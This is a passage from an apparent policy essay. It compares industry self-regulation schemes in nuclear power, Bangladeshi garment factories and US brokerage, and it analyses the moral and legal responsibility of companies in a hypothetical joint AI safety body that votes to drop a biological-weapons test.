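Safety improved after 1979. Around 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong, and by 1990 about once. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator had joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been growing for years, but neither INPO's inspectors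 nor the NRC's had caught it.

AI developers would find this model hard to copy in one respect. In the 1980s most power companies sold electricity in separate territories at prices that state governments set, so they lost no customers by showing a neighbour their mistakes. An OpenAI engineer lent to inspect Anthropic would see information worth a great deal to OpenAI.

### Clothing: two agreements in Bangladesh

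On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in its five clothing factories. Western companies had sent private auditors to Bangladeshi factories for years, and some of those auditors had checked factories in the building without examining its structure.

Large buyers were the dominant parties in this industry. A factory that lost H&M or Walmart as a customer might have to close, but either buyer could find another factory. Buyers had usually used this power to get lower prices and faster delivery, which left factory owners with little money for fire doors or stronger columns.

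Unions had already drafted a binding safety agreement. The American company PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed it in 2012, but it needed four companies to take effect. After the collapse, H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, agreed to a revised version, and dozens of mostly European companies followed within days. More than 200 eventually signed what became the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (the Bangladesh Accord).

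Gap would sign only if the unions weakened the clause on settling disputes, which it feared would expose it to lawsuits in the United States. The unions refused. In July, Gap, Walmart and other North American companies launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

| | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Over 200 companies; two global union federations and their Bangladeshi affiliates | Fewer than 30 companies |
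| Governing body | Equal numbers from companies and unions, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | Four company representatives, four outsiders and an independent chair |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Funding | Companies paid by volume of purchases, up to $500,000 a year | Companies paid by volume of purchases, up to $1 million a year |
| Penalty for a factory | Loss of orders from all signatories | Loss of orders from all members |
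| Penalty for a company | Binding arbitration that unions could start | Mainly the loss of membership |

Both bodies sent engineers into the factories, published their findings and drew up repair plans. Their most powerful tool was telling members to stop buying from owners who refused to make repairs, because an owner could ignore one customer's complaint but not a ban by all the customers in a scheme. The buyers' dominance had helped to make the factories dangerous, and the schemes used it to force owners to fix them.

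The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance differed mainly in what buyers owed. The Accord required each company to negotiate terms that made repairs affordable for its suppliers, through higher prices, loans or other help. If a company didn't, the unions could take it to the joint committee and then to arbitration, and courts in the company's home country could enforce the award. The Alliance arranged loans for factories, but unions had no right to enforce the promises made by the Alliance's member companies.

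#### The arbitration cases

In 2016 the two union federations used this right to bring cases against two global brands, whose names remain confidential, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The unions claimed that the brands had not made their suppliers carry out repairs on time and had not helped to make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the cases could go ahead.

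Both brands then settled, so the arbitrators never decided whether either had broken the agreement. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

These cases show that a voluntary agreement between companies can cost a signatory money without any new law, provided that someone other than a competitor has the right to complain and wants to use it. Companies rarely sue each other over a shared safety pledge, because each could be sued next.

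#### Why the comparison isn't clean

By the end of 2018 the Bangladesh Accord reported that factories had fixed about 90 percent of the problems its first inspections had found. The Alliance reported 93 percent. On these figures alone, the Accord's inclusion of unions and arbitration appears to have made no difference.

But the Alliance's factories weren't like the Bangladesh Accord's. There were fewer than half as many, and the Alliance's members had chosen them for their own reasons. Each scheme reported its own progress, and either could raise its average by dropping the factories furthest behind. A few hundred factories supplied members of both schemes, so a repair that one scheme had forced could count towards the other's total. The schemes also followed a common technical standard and competed for public approval, so the Alliance might have done less without the Accord.

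Laura Boudreau ran a much cleaner test within the Alliance, published in *Econometrica* in 2024. She randomly chose which of 84 supplier factories would first face pressure from the buyers to set up the worker-management safety committees that Bangladeshi law requires. Those factories complied more with the law and did somewhat better on measures of safety. Pressure from large buyers can therefore change what factories do, even in a scheme that companies run. The experiment didn't test whether the buyers would keep their own promises without an outside enforcer.

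Factory owners had to make most of the changes, but neither scheme gave them a vote. They and the Bangladeshi government eventually pushed back. In 2020 a new council, in which owners, buyers and unions have equal representation, took over the Bangladesh Accord's inspections. The buyers and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021 to keep the right to arbitration.

### Finance: self-regulation with the force of law

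FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The firms fund it through fees.

The NASD began in 1939 as a voluntary body under a law Congress had passed the year before. The law let the NASD forbid its members to give outside dealers better prices than they gave the public. A dealer that stayed out lost the trade discount and could hardly compete, so most joined. This was a form of go-it-alone power, though Congress had authorised it. In 1983 Congress required nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong.

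FINRA's staff examine firms' records, and its hearing panels can fine, suspend or expel firms. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest penalty at the time, and ordered it to repay customers about $12.6 million more. Expulsion matters most, because a broker generally must belong to FINRA to deal with the public.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court. In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, a federal court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body could otherwise put a company out of business without government review.

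The SEC's oversight has also mattered because strong members can capture even a compulsory body. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The NASD was supposed to police those dealers, but the SEC concluded in 1996 that they had too much influence over it. The SEC censured the NASD and made it promise to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

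Unequal size among member firms is still an issue in FINRA's governance. Before the 2007 merger that created FINRA, every NASD member could vote for every elected seat on the board. Since then, small, medium and large firms have each elected their own representatives, and people from outside the industry hold many of the other seats. Some small firms opposed the change because they would lose the voting power that their numbers gave them. Each member received $35,000 when the merger went through, which may have reduced the opposition.

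FINRA's effect on misconduct is hard to measure because no comparable group of brokers works outside it. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that the share exceeded 15 percent at some of the largest firms. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of the advisers who did found another job in the industry within a year. These records exist and are public partly because of FINRA. The figures also show that its power to expel doesn't remove most offenders.

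#### What an AI body on this model would lack

SAFA would run without government oversight, according to Stan. It could copy some parts of FINRA by contract, but FINRA's most important parts come from law.

| What FINRA has | Could a voluntary AI body have it? |
|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | No; a developer could refuse to join or leave later |
| Examinations of members' records | Yes, if members agree to open them |
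| Power to fine | Yes, against members that have agreed to pay |
| Expulsion that ends a firm's business | Only if customers, insurers or governments insist on membership |
| Government approval of rules, and appeals | No, unless a government takes on the task |

Fines are a weak threat when membership is voluntary, because a developer can leave rather than pay more than membership is worth to it. Membership could be worth a lot to a small company that needs a certificate to sell to banks, but it might be worth very little to a company the size of Google, which customers would probably use anyway. SAFA's penalties could therefore constrain its weakest members most, even if its rules were the same for everyone.

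The lack of oversight also matters, because the founders could adopt rules that mainly hurt their competitors without first getting an agency's approval. The Nasdaq case suggests this could realistically happen, since the dealers got what they wanted in a body that the SEC was already supervising.

### When power strengthened an agreement

The table compares the arrangements by the same parts, with Responsible Care as it was before the 2002 redesign.

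| Arrangement | Strongest party | Who set the rules | Who checked | What a breach could cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Large, well-known companies | The trade association | Each company itself | Expulsion, in theory | Pollution fell no faster than elsewhere; probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | The federal regulator | The power companies | Institute staff and engineers from other companies | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a shutdown order | Far fewer emergency shutdowns; no comparison group |
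| Bangladesh Accord | Large buyers | Buyers and unions | Independent engineers | Lost orders for factories; arbitration for buyers | About 90% of hazards fixed |
| Alliance | Large buyers | Buyers, with outsiders on the board | Engineers the Alliance approved | Lost orders for factories; little for buyers | About 93% of hazards fixed |
| FINRA | The SEC | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA's examiners | Fines; loss of the right to deal with the public | Hard to measure; no comparison group |

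Andrew King argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigning groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the better ones often use third parties to check compliance. The certified version of Responsible Care suggests that checking alone achieves little. The checker has to examine the result that matters, and someone has to be able to act on the findings.

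Outside pressure strengthened an agreement when a member couldn't escape the penalty by leaving. A power company that left INPO would still have faced the NRC and had trouble with its insurance. A broker can't leave FINRA and stay in business, and a Bangladeshi factory couldn't easily replace all the customers that belonged to a scheme. By contrast, a chemical company that left Responsible Care lost some reputation and perhaps some relief from planned inspections. In terms of the bargaining example, the effective penalties worsened the outside option of a member that broke the rules.

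Agreements were also easier to make binding when the strongest party wanted to change other people's conduct more than it wanted to protect its own. H&M and Walmart could be strict about fire doors because other companies owned the factories. Strong members resisted agreements that restricted their own conduct. Gap and Walmart stayed out of an agreement that unions could enforce against them, and the Nasdaq dealers weakened a body meant to police their prices. H&M is the most encouraging exception because it accepted arbitration against itself, though it did so three weeks after a disaster that killed more than a thousand people.

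Dominant members also kept terms weak when they put full membership ahead of better performance. The large chemical companies wanted to repair the whole industry's reputation, and a strict code would have driven away some of the companies whose accidents worried them most. An outside authority can also reduce the pressure for a stricter code if it rewards membership alone, as the workplace-safety agency seems to have done by planning fewer inspections of members.

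Leading AI developers are in the position of the Nasdaq dealers rather than the clothing buyers, because safety rules for frontier models restrict the leaders first. Large customers, insurers and governments are closer to H&M. They depend on the developers' products but don't build frontier models, so they could insist on a strict audit without having to pass it themselves.

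## Moral responsibility for a decision every member approved

Suppose five AI developers belong to a safety body that makes them test each new model before release, to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The members unanimously agree to drop the test. A model released without it later helps someone cause serious harm. Asked to account for this, a member might offer four excuses:

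- The body made the decision, not us.
- Our vote changed nothing.
- We had no real choice.
- We objected in private.

Each excuse may be partly true, but if every member is excused by one of them, nobody is to blame for a harmful decision that five companies approved.

### "The body made the decision"

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He described it in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. A joint safety body has the problem at two levels, because several companies shape the decision and many people shape each company's position.

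One response is to blame only the organisation. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects that this makes all the members equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each did. Individuals still have to bear the penalty and carry out the reforms. He accepts that society should sometimes fine organisations, but he does not think that is enough.

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees offer a more exact test in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person chose freely, the choice was one of the causes, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They wrote these conditions for individuals, but the conditions can also apply to a company whose leaders decide how it votes.

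A responsibility void is an outcome that several people bring about together and for which none of them is responsible. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who forget to agree on a meeting place. There are two equally likely places, and each goes to a different one. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option that made it less likely.

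Votes can also seem to produce responsibility voids. In the earlier example of a three-member standards body, majority votes on separate questions led to a decision that two members opposed. If a model's release depended on three conditions and each member doubted a different one, every condition would pass by two votes to one, although all three members opposed the release. Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that each voter in such cases can cite their own consistent votes to deny responsibility.

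Braham and van Hees reply that any of the three could have stopped the release by voting against a second condition. That member would have had to vote against its real opinion on the condition, so whether there is a responsibility void depends on whether it is reasonable to expect such a vote. A consensus rule avoids the problem here because every condition has an objector, so none would pass.

Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, only a procedure with a dictator, who can force any of them, guarantees that there will be neither voids, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, nor fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, a hiring committee might split equally between Ben, Alice and Charlie, with the chair breaking the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice both work on the theory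 of voting, so a member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a voting theorist, but not for hiring a man.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids. For the five developers, this means asking what each one is responsible for, since the answers may differ.

### "Our vote changed nothing"

Under majority rule, a measure that passed 5–0 would still have passed 4–1 if any one member had voted no. By the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have happened anyway, none of the five votes caused it.

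Braham and van Hees use a weaker test, in which a vote is a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of votes that was enough to decide the matter. Here three of the five votes are enough and two are not, so each vote was a necessary part of any group of three that included it, and was therefore a cause. Each member could also have voted no, which would have lowered its chance of contributing to the outcome. On this account all five are responsible, though none could have prevented the outcome alone.

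The weaker test of responsibility is unnecessary when a decision requires consensus. All five votes were needed, so each member could have kept the safety test in place by withholding its vote, and a member that claims its vote changed nothing is wrong.

This assumes that a veto stops the outcome. Suppose instead that A, the dominant member, has go-it-alone power and will drop the test for its own models whatever the body decides, and that the harm comes from one of those models.

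| Situation | If only B had refused | If only A had refused |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 5–0 vote | The test is dropped, 4–1 | The test is dropped, 4–1 |
| Consensus that binds everyone | The test stays | The test stays |
| Consensus, but A can act alone | A drops the test without the body's approval | The test stays |

B, C, D and E can still veto the body's text, but a veto no longer prevents the harm, so they can again offer the excuse that objecting would have been futile. A cannot use this excuse, because it could have prevented the harm by continuing to test. The excuse covers the others only for what A does. If B drops the test as well, B is responsible for its own untested models.

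The strength of B's excuse depends on what A did. If A dropped the test before the vote, B's approval came too late to cause that. If A waited for the vote but would have gone ahead regardless, B's vote was part of how the decision came about. B can then say that the test would have been dropped anyway, which is a weaker excuse than having played no part.

Thompson is suspicious of the excuse that someone else would have done it. If it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others, and nobody is left to blame. But his argument works best when the people are interchangeable, and these five aren't, so accepting B's excuse still leaves A responsible.

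A might use the same excuse about developers outside the body, as the usual argument against pausing alone does. The leading laboratories are much closer to being interchangeable, so Thompson's objection applies more strongly to them. At most, the excuse covers a company that doesn't pause alone, but not one that refuses a joint pause its rivals would accept.

### How people behave when they share a decision

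People may feel less responsible in a group than these arguments say they are. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn a choice between 10 euros and saving the life of a mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups 58.6 percent took it, and no group saved its mice. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were more willing to take the money. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

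In this experiment, any member could cause the harm, and preventing it required all eight to refuse, which is the reverse of a veto. The rule resembles a race in which any developer can release a dangerous model. Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when the alternative to the 10 euros was a donation to a charity for children with cancer. In one version the members chose in turn, and once somebody had taken the money, hardly any of the later members donated. The first developer to break a norm may therefore make it much easier for the others to break it too.

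Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2020) tested unanimity directly in *Moral Transgressions by Groups*. Groups of three voted on whether to keep $1.50 that the researchers had set aside for a charity for critically ill children. Keeping the money required one, two or all three votes, depending on the group.

| Votes needed to take the money | Voted to take it | Voted to take it when they knew their vote would decide |
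|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 49% |
| Two | 73% | 63% |
| Three | 79% | 78% |

The right-hand column comes from a separate version of the experiment, which rules out the explanation that people vote no to avoid doing wrong themselves while hoping the others will take the money. Under unanimity, people were more willing to do wrong even when they knew they could stop it. This seems to be partly because they shared the guilt. When random draws replaced the other two votes, the share voting to take the money under unanimity fell from 78 to 67 percent.

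So a veto makes each member more responsible but also more willing to approve. It can still protect the victim. If the votes in each group were independent, the figures in the middle column would mean that 96 percent of groups would take the money when one vote was enough, 82 percent under majority rule and 49 percent under unanimity.

Whether a group with vetoes does better than a single person depends on who is in it. Campos-Mercade (2022), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, studied cases in which one person's costly act is enough to secure the moral outcome, as with a veto. A group is less likely than one person alone to secure that outcome if most people are moral, but more likely if most people aren't, because it needs only one moral member.

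#### Whom outsiders blame

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, studied how people harmed by a vote blame the voters. Their 144 participants formed groups of six, each with three voters. The voters chose in turn between 5 points for everyone and a split that gave each voter 9 points and each non-voter 1, and two votes were enough to decide. One non-voter could then pay a point to deduct up to 7 points from the voters. The table shows the average deductions when the unequal split won.

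| What the voter did | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Cast the deciding vote for the unequal split | 2.12 |
| Voted for it while the outcome was still open | 1.72 |
| Voted for it after the others had settled the matter | 0.86 |
| Voted against it | 0.15 |

About a fifth of the voters who wanted the unequal split tried to leave the deciding vote to someone else. However, Kraus (2023), in *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making*, couldn't reproduce the extra punishment for the deciding voter and found that punishment depended on how unkind the vote was, so the gap between 2.12 and 1.72 may not be reliable. The much larger gap between supporters and open opponents is the one that matters for a member deciding whether to dissent.

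People can also shift blame by letting someone else decide. In an experiment Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher reported in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), one player could choose a fair or an unfair split or let a second player choose. If the second player chose the unfair split, the people who lost out mainly punished that player. Feess and colleagues cite a later experiment by Oexl and Grossman in which delegating shifted blame even when the second player could choose only between two unfair splits. A dominant developer might similarly escape blame by narrowing the options to two bad ones and letting the whole body choose.

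These experiments cover different parts of the problem:

| Experiment | Tested unanimity? | Did the deciders have unequal power? |
|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | No; any one of eight could cause the harm | No |
| Feess and colleagues | Yes, and compared it with other rules | No |
| Bartling and colleagues | No; majority rule | No, though they voted in turn |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012 | No | Yes; one could decide or delegate |

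None of these studies combined unanimity with a member who could cause the harm alone, so they don't test the reasonable guess that members in B's position would feel even less responsible than the voters in Feess's experiment.

### "We had no real choice"

Suppose B approved because A supplies its chips, or because its customers would have left if it had fallen out with A. Thompson compares officials who plead that they had no choice with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, though from options he didn't set. Thompson would judge an official by the alternatives that were realistically available.

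Braham and van Hees excuse a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking death. Losing customers is a much smaller sacrifice, and the danger from a biological weapon is much greater than the loss from a robbery. But a small developer has a serious case for being excused if a veto would bankrupt it, especially if A would drop the test anyway.

Even then, B had options besides simply approving or rejecting the change, such as asking for a delay or approving it only in return for monitoring after release. Thompson similarly argues that regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but could still have required them to spend more on safety. Pressure from A may excuse B's vote without excusing its failure to ask for anything.

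Thompson also asks who set up a process likely to fail, and who could have repaired it. In this example A has most of that responsibility. The others share it if they helped design a body that counted silence as consent, or if they did nothing after noticing that A could ignore the result. Thompson would appoint specific people to watch for such defects in future, so that everyone knows whom to blame if nobody fixes them. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, and he admits that the two requirements can conflict. They do in frontier AI, where many of the best-informed people have worked for the companies they would oversee.

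### What futility doesn't excuse

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* that people can be accountable for a harm even if they made no difference to it. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned much as it did if any one of them had been missing. On Kutz's view, each airman is still accountable for what they did together, because he intentionally took part in it.

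On Kutz's argument, B is responsible only to the extent that it took part. If the text merely lets members drop the test, B took part in giving permission, but A alone released the model. If B also helped A draft the change and defend it in public, B took a greater part.

In *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control*, Björnsson (2010) argues that people can be jointly responsible for an outcome that none of them controls. In his cases, none would seem responsible if natural causes had played the others' part, so their joint responsibility can't be the sum of individual shares. If he is right, one should ask what B, C, D and E could have done together. A might have ignored one veto but kept the test if all four had publicly called its plan dangerous. In that case, the four could not truthfully say "we couldn't have stopped it" as a group, even though none of them could have stopped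 A alone.

B's signature also gives A something it can't produce alone, a statement that five leading developers consider the test unnecessary. A can drop the test without the others, but under consensus the statement requires every member's approval. If a government then drops its own plans for such a test, B helped to bring this about and can't excuse itself by saying that refusing to sign would have made no difference. Responsibility is fragmented here in Braham and van Hees's sense, because A is responsible for the untested model and all five are responsible for reassuring the public.

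This reassurance is most convincing when it comes from a company known for caution, so the member with the strongest private doubts may do the most damage by signing.

### "We objected in private"

A private objection doesn't correct the impression B's signature gives. It also proves that B knew about the danger, which makes it harder for B to plead ignorance later. The objection counts in B's favour if it changed the text, but outsiders can't see whether it did.

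B's duty to do more depends on how serious the danger is and how much B would lose by speaking out. If a veto would keep the test in place, B should normally use it. Otherwise, B can still refuse to sign, sign with a published reservation, object publicly or leave. B would lose least by publishing a reservation, which also corrects the false impression that B agreed.

Consensus bodies often leave no room for reservations, because they count anyone who doesn't block a decision as agreeing with it. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee, by contrast, publishes how each member voted. In a 2005 statement that Bartling and colleagues quote, the bank explained that the committee decides by majority without seeking consensus and that its members are individually accountable. A safety body could keep its consensus rule and still publish which members supported a decision and which merely chose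 not to block it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar inside each company. Every important decision would have a named owner and a record, made beforehand, of who challenged it and what they said. An independent supervisor would see the challengers' names, while the public would learn who owned the decision, whether anyone had challenged it and what happened. They think the most useful measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge. Hiding the challengers' names from the public protects junior staff. This would suit a joint body less well, since the public would still count B's signature as full support. But a company that depends on A for chips might not object at all under any other arrangement.

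#### Staying inside

The best argument against leaving is that it removes a cautious member and lets A carry on. B may also expect to win a more important argument next year if it doesn't make enemies now. Braham and van Hees discuss a case that supports staying. They hold that Ralph Nader's supporters in Florida share responsibility for George W. Bush's victory in the 2000 American presidential election, even though those supporters voted for the candidate they believed in, because they could have voted for Al Gore. A developer that leaves in protest may likewise act on its values but make the result worse, if its vote would have blocked something harmful.

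But the argument can justify silence indefinitely. The historian James C. Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in Lyndon Johnson's White House, described an "effectiveness trap" in a 1968 article about Vietnam. Officials who doubted the war kept quiet to preserve their influence on later issues, and then kept quiet about those too. His colleagues also got used to one regular critic, George Ball, whose objections let them feel they had heard the other side.

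A member that stays should therefore be able to name something its presence changed, and should decide in advance what would make it leave. It can also speak out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that tests alignment methods, stayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A company that depends on its rivals may find it harder to speak this openly than an employee whose employer tolerates it.

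### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Technology companies have already built a joint system in which each member can say that the final decision was its own. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database for identifying terrorist content in December 2016 and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism the following year. When a member finds a terrorist video or image, it can add a digital fingerprint of the file, called a "hash", to the database. The hash identifies the file without storing it, and other members can search for matching files on their own services.

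The system is useful because copies spread quickly. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, members shared hashes for more than 800 different versions of his video. A small platform could not have found them all by itself.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised such arrangements in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). Outsiders can't inspect the database, so they can't tell how many entries are mistakes. One company's mistake can also spread to the rest. A common list makes disputed judgments look like an agreed standard. The largest companies have the most influence over that standard, and smaller ones adopt it because they can't afford to develop their own. Douek accepts some cooperation between platforms but wants much more openness and outside oversight.

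The forum consistently answers that members only share information. Each company applies its own rules, and a match doesn't automatically lead to removal. The forum has also become an independent organisation with an advisory committee that includes governments and civil-society groups. It publishes yearly transparency reports and the categories it uses for hashes, and it commissioned a human-rights assessment, published in 2021.

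These steps answer part of the criticism, but they don't give outsiders a way to check individual entries. The claim that each company decides for itself is also less convincing for small members. Suppose a large company wrongly adds a hash for a video that documents a war crime, and a small platform with three moderators deletes every match without reviewing it. The large company can say it deleted nothing from the small platform, and the small platform can say it relied on an expert's judgment.

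Neither excuse works completely. The large company is responsible for a careless entry because it knew others would rely on the entry. The small platform is responsible for deleting the video without watching it, though less so if it couldn't afford to check. If the person who posted the video wins an appeal on one platform but the hash stays in the database, the companies that run the forum are responsible for a system that doesn't pass on corrections.

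The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could divide responsibility in much the same way if it certifies auditors. A developer could say that it hired a certified auditor, and the Authority could say that the developer chose the auditor. To prevent this, the Authority would need to say in advance who must act when an auditor turns out to be careless, and who must warn the other developers that used that auditor.

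## Legal responsibility of members and of the joint body

Someone harmed because the five developers dropped their biological-weapons test could sue the safety body, its member developers, or both, but would need a different argument for each. Customers who were not physically harmed could also sue, claiming that the developers' agreement was itself illegal. American courts have heard versions of all these claims in older industries, and AI companies already face claims of the last kind.

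### When a standards body is liable

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that most American states have made law. In the 1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Unlike the products of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, the device had a short time delay. In 1971 Hydrolevel won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers.

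A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for an insurer, and they planned a letter asking whether the code allowed a time delay. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then showed it to customers.

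In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that ASME was liable under antitrust law, even though its leaders had not approved the scheme and ASME gained nothing from it. Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME, and the majority thought liability would make ASME take more care to prevent misuse of its name. The manufacturer and the insurer had settled before the trial, so ASME alone was liable for the jury's award.

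The decision makes a body liable when people use its authority to hurt a competitor, but not for every standard that turns out badly. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would run the same risk as ASME if an engineer from one of its founders could interpret a rule that determined whether Cohere's model passed.

In 2004, Congress limited the antitrust damages that a standards body can owe. A body that notifies the government of its work now owes at most the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. To qualify, it also needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. A body controlled by only three developers might not qualify. Even if it did, the limit would not cover the companies that take part in it.

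#### Negligent standards

A standards body can also harm people without favouring anyone. The American Association of Blood Banks set standards for most American blood banks and inspected them. In August 1984 William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery. There was no direct test for the virus yet, but blood banks could have screened out many infected donors with an existing hepatitis test. The association had opposed requiring that test. A jury found the association 30 percent responsible.

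In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld the verdict against the association. The court reasoned that the association owed patients reasonable care because it had invited blood banks, hospitals and patients to rely on its advice. It also refused to give the association special immunity.

A California appeals court disagreed in 1999, in a case involving the same association and a similar infection. It held that the association owed the patient no duty, partly because so much about AIDS had been uncertain at the time. An AI safety body would probably cite that decision, since experts disagree about which tests detect dangerous models. The argument gets weaker the more a body encourages reliance. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance that developers may ignore, but a body that certified models as safe would invite hospitals and banks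 to trust its judgment.

### When members answer for a joint decision

If a joint body is a registered non-profit corporation, a member company normally does not have to cover its debts merely because it paid fees and voted. The company remains liable for its own actions. The White House Accord created no such body, so its signatories do not have this protection.

*Hall v. du Pont* (1972) is the main case for going further. Children in several states had been injured while playing with blasting caps (small explosive charges) they had found. Many couldn't prove who had made the cap, because it had exploded. They sued six manufacturers, almost the whole American industry, along with the trade association. They claimed the companies had followed common safety practices, delegated some safety work to the association and left warnings off the individual caps.

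Judge Jack Weinstein let the case go ahead. If the companies jointly controlled the risk, and one of them probably made the cap, each company might have to prove that the cap wasn't its own. The children could show joint control through an explicit agreement, behaviour that implied one, or common adherence to an industry standard.

This ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, and the court later sent individual cases to the places where the accidents had happened. Weinstein warned that the idea suited an industry of five or ten producers and might be unfair to one with countless small ones. In 1980 California's highest court declined to apply it to about 200 makers of a pregnancy drug.

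Frontier AI is concentrated enough for Weinstein's reasoning to apply. But his main aim was to help people who couldn't identify the manufacturer, and an AI company's records will often show whose model an attacker used. *Hall* would matter most if the attacker had used several models and nobody could tell which had supplied the crucial step. If the records are clear, a developer whose model played no part would have a good argument that it shouldn't be liable, even if it had voted to drop the test.

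Members can also be liable for how they win a vote. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose code most American states and cities adopt, was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Steel tubing makers, led by the largest, Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390.

Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused it the immunity that companies have when they lobby a government. A $3.8 million jury award, which antitrust law triples, stood. The Court did not object to companies persuading a standards body with evidence. The law can therefore sometimes reach invisible weighting, though few dominant members leave proof as obvious as 230 new voters.

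### Governments that act through an organisation

Governments have blamed the organisations they belong to more often than companies have, and international lawyers have worked out the limits of this defence in some detail.

The International Tin Council, whose members were more than twenty governments and the European Economic Community, bought and sold tin to steady the price. In October 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers, who sued the members. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1989 that only the Council owed the money. British law had given the Council the legal capacities of a company, and it had signed the contracts in its own name. The judges found no rule of international law that made members pay.

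The ruling rests largely on English law. The members still paid the creditors £182.5 million in a settlement the next year, since governments that left such debts unpaid might have found it harder to do business through organisations later.

In 2011 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that the United Nations elects, adopted articles on the responsibility of international organisations. They start from the position that membership alone does not make a state responsible for what its organisation does. A member can become responsible in a few situations:

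- It knowingly helps the organisation do something unlawful, directs and controls it, or coerces it.
- It uses the organisation to get around one of its own obligations.
- It accepts responsibility towards the injured party, or leads that party to rely on it.

Voting under the organisation's rules doesn't by itself count as help. But the Commission adds in its commentary that in borderline cases the size of the membership and the nature of a member's involvement may be decisive. A dominant member of a small organisation is therefore more exposed to responsibility than a minor member of a large one. The articles are not a treaty, and the Commission acknowledged that it had little practice to draw on.

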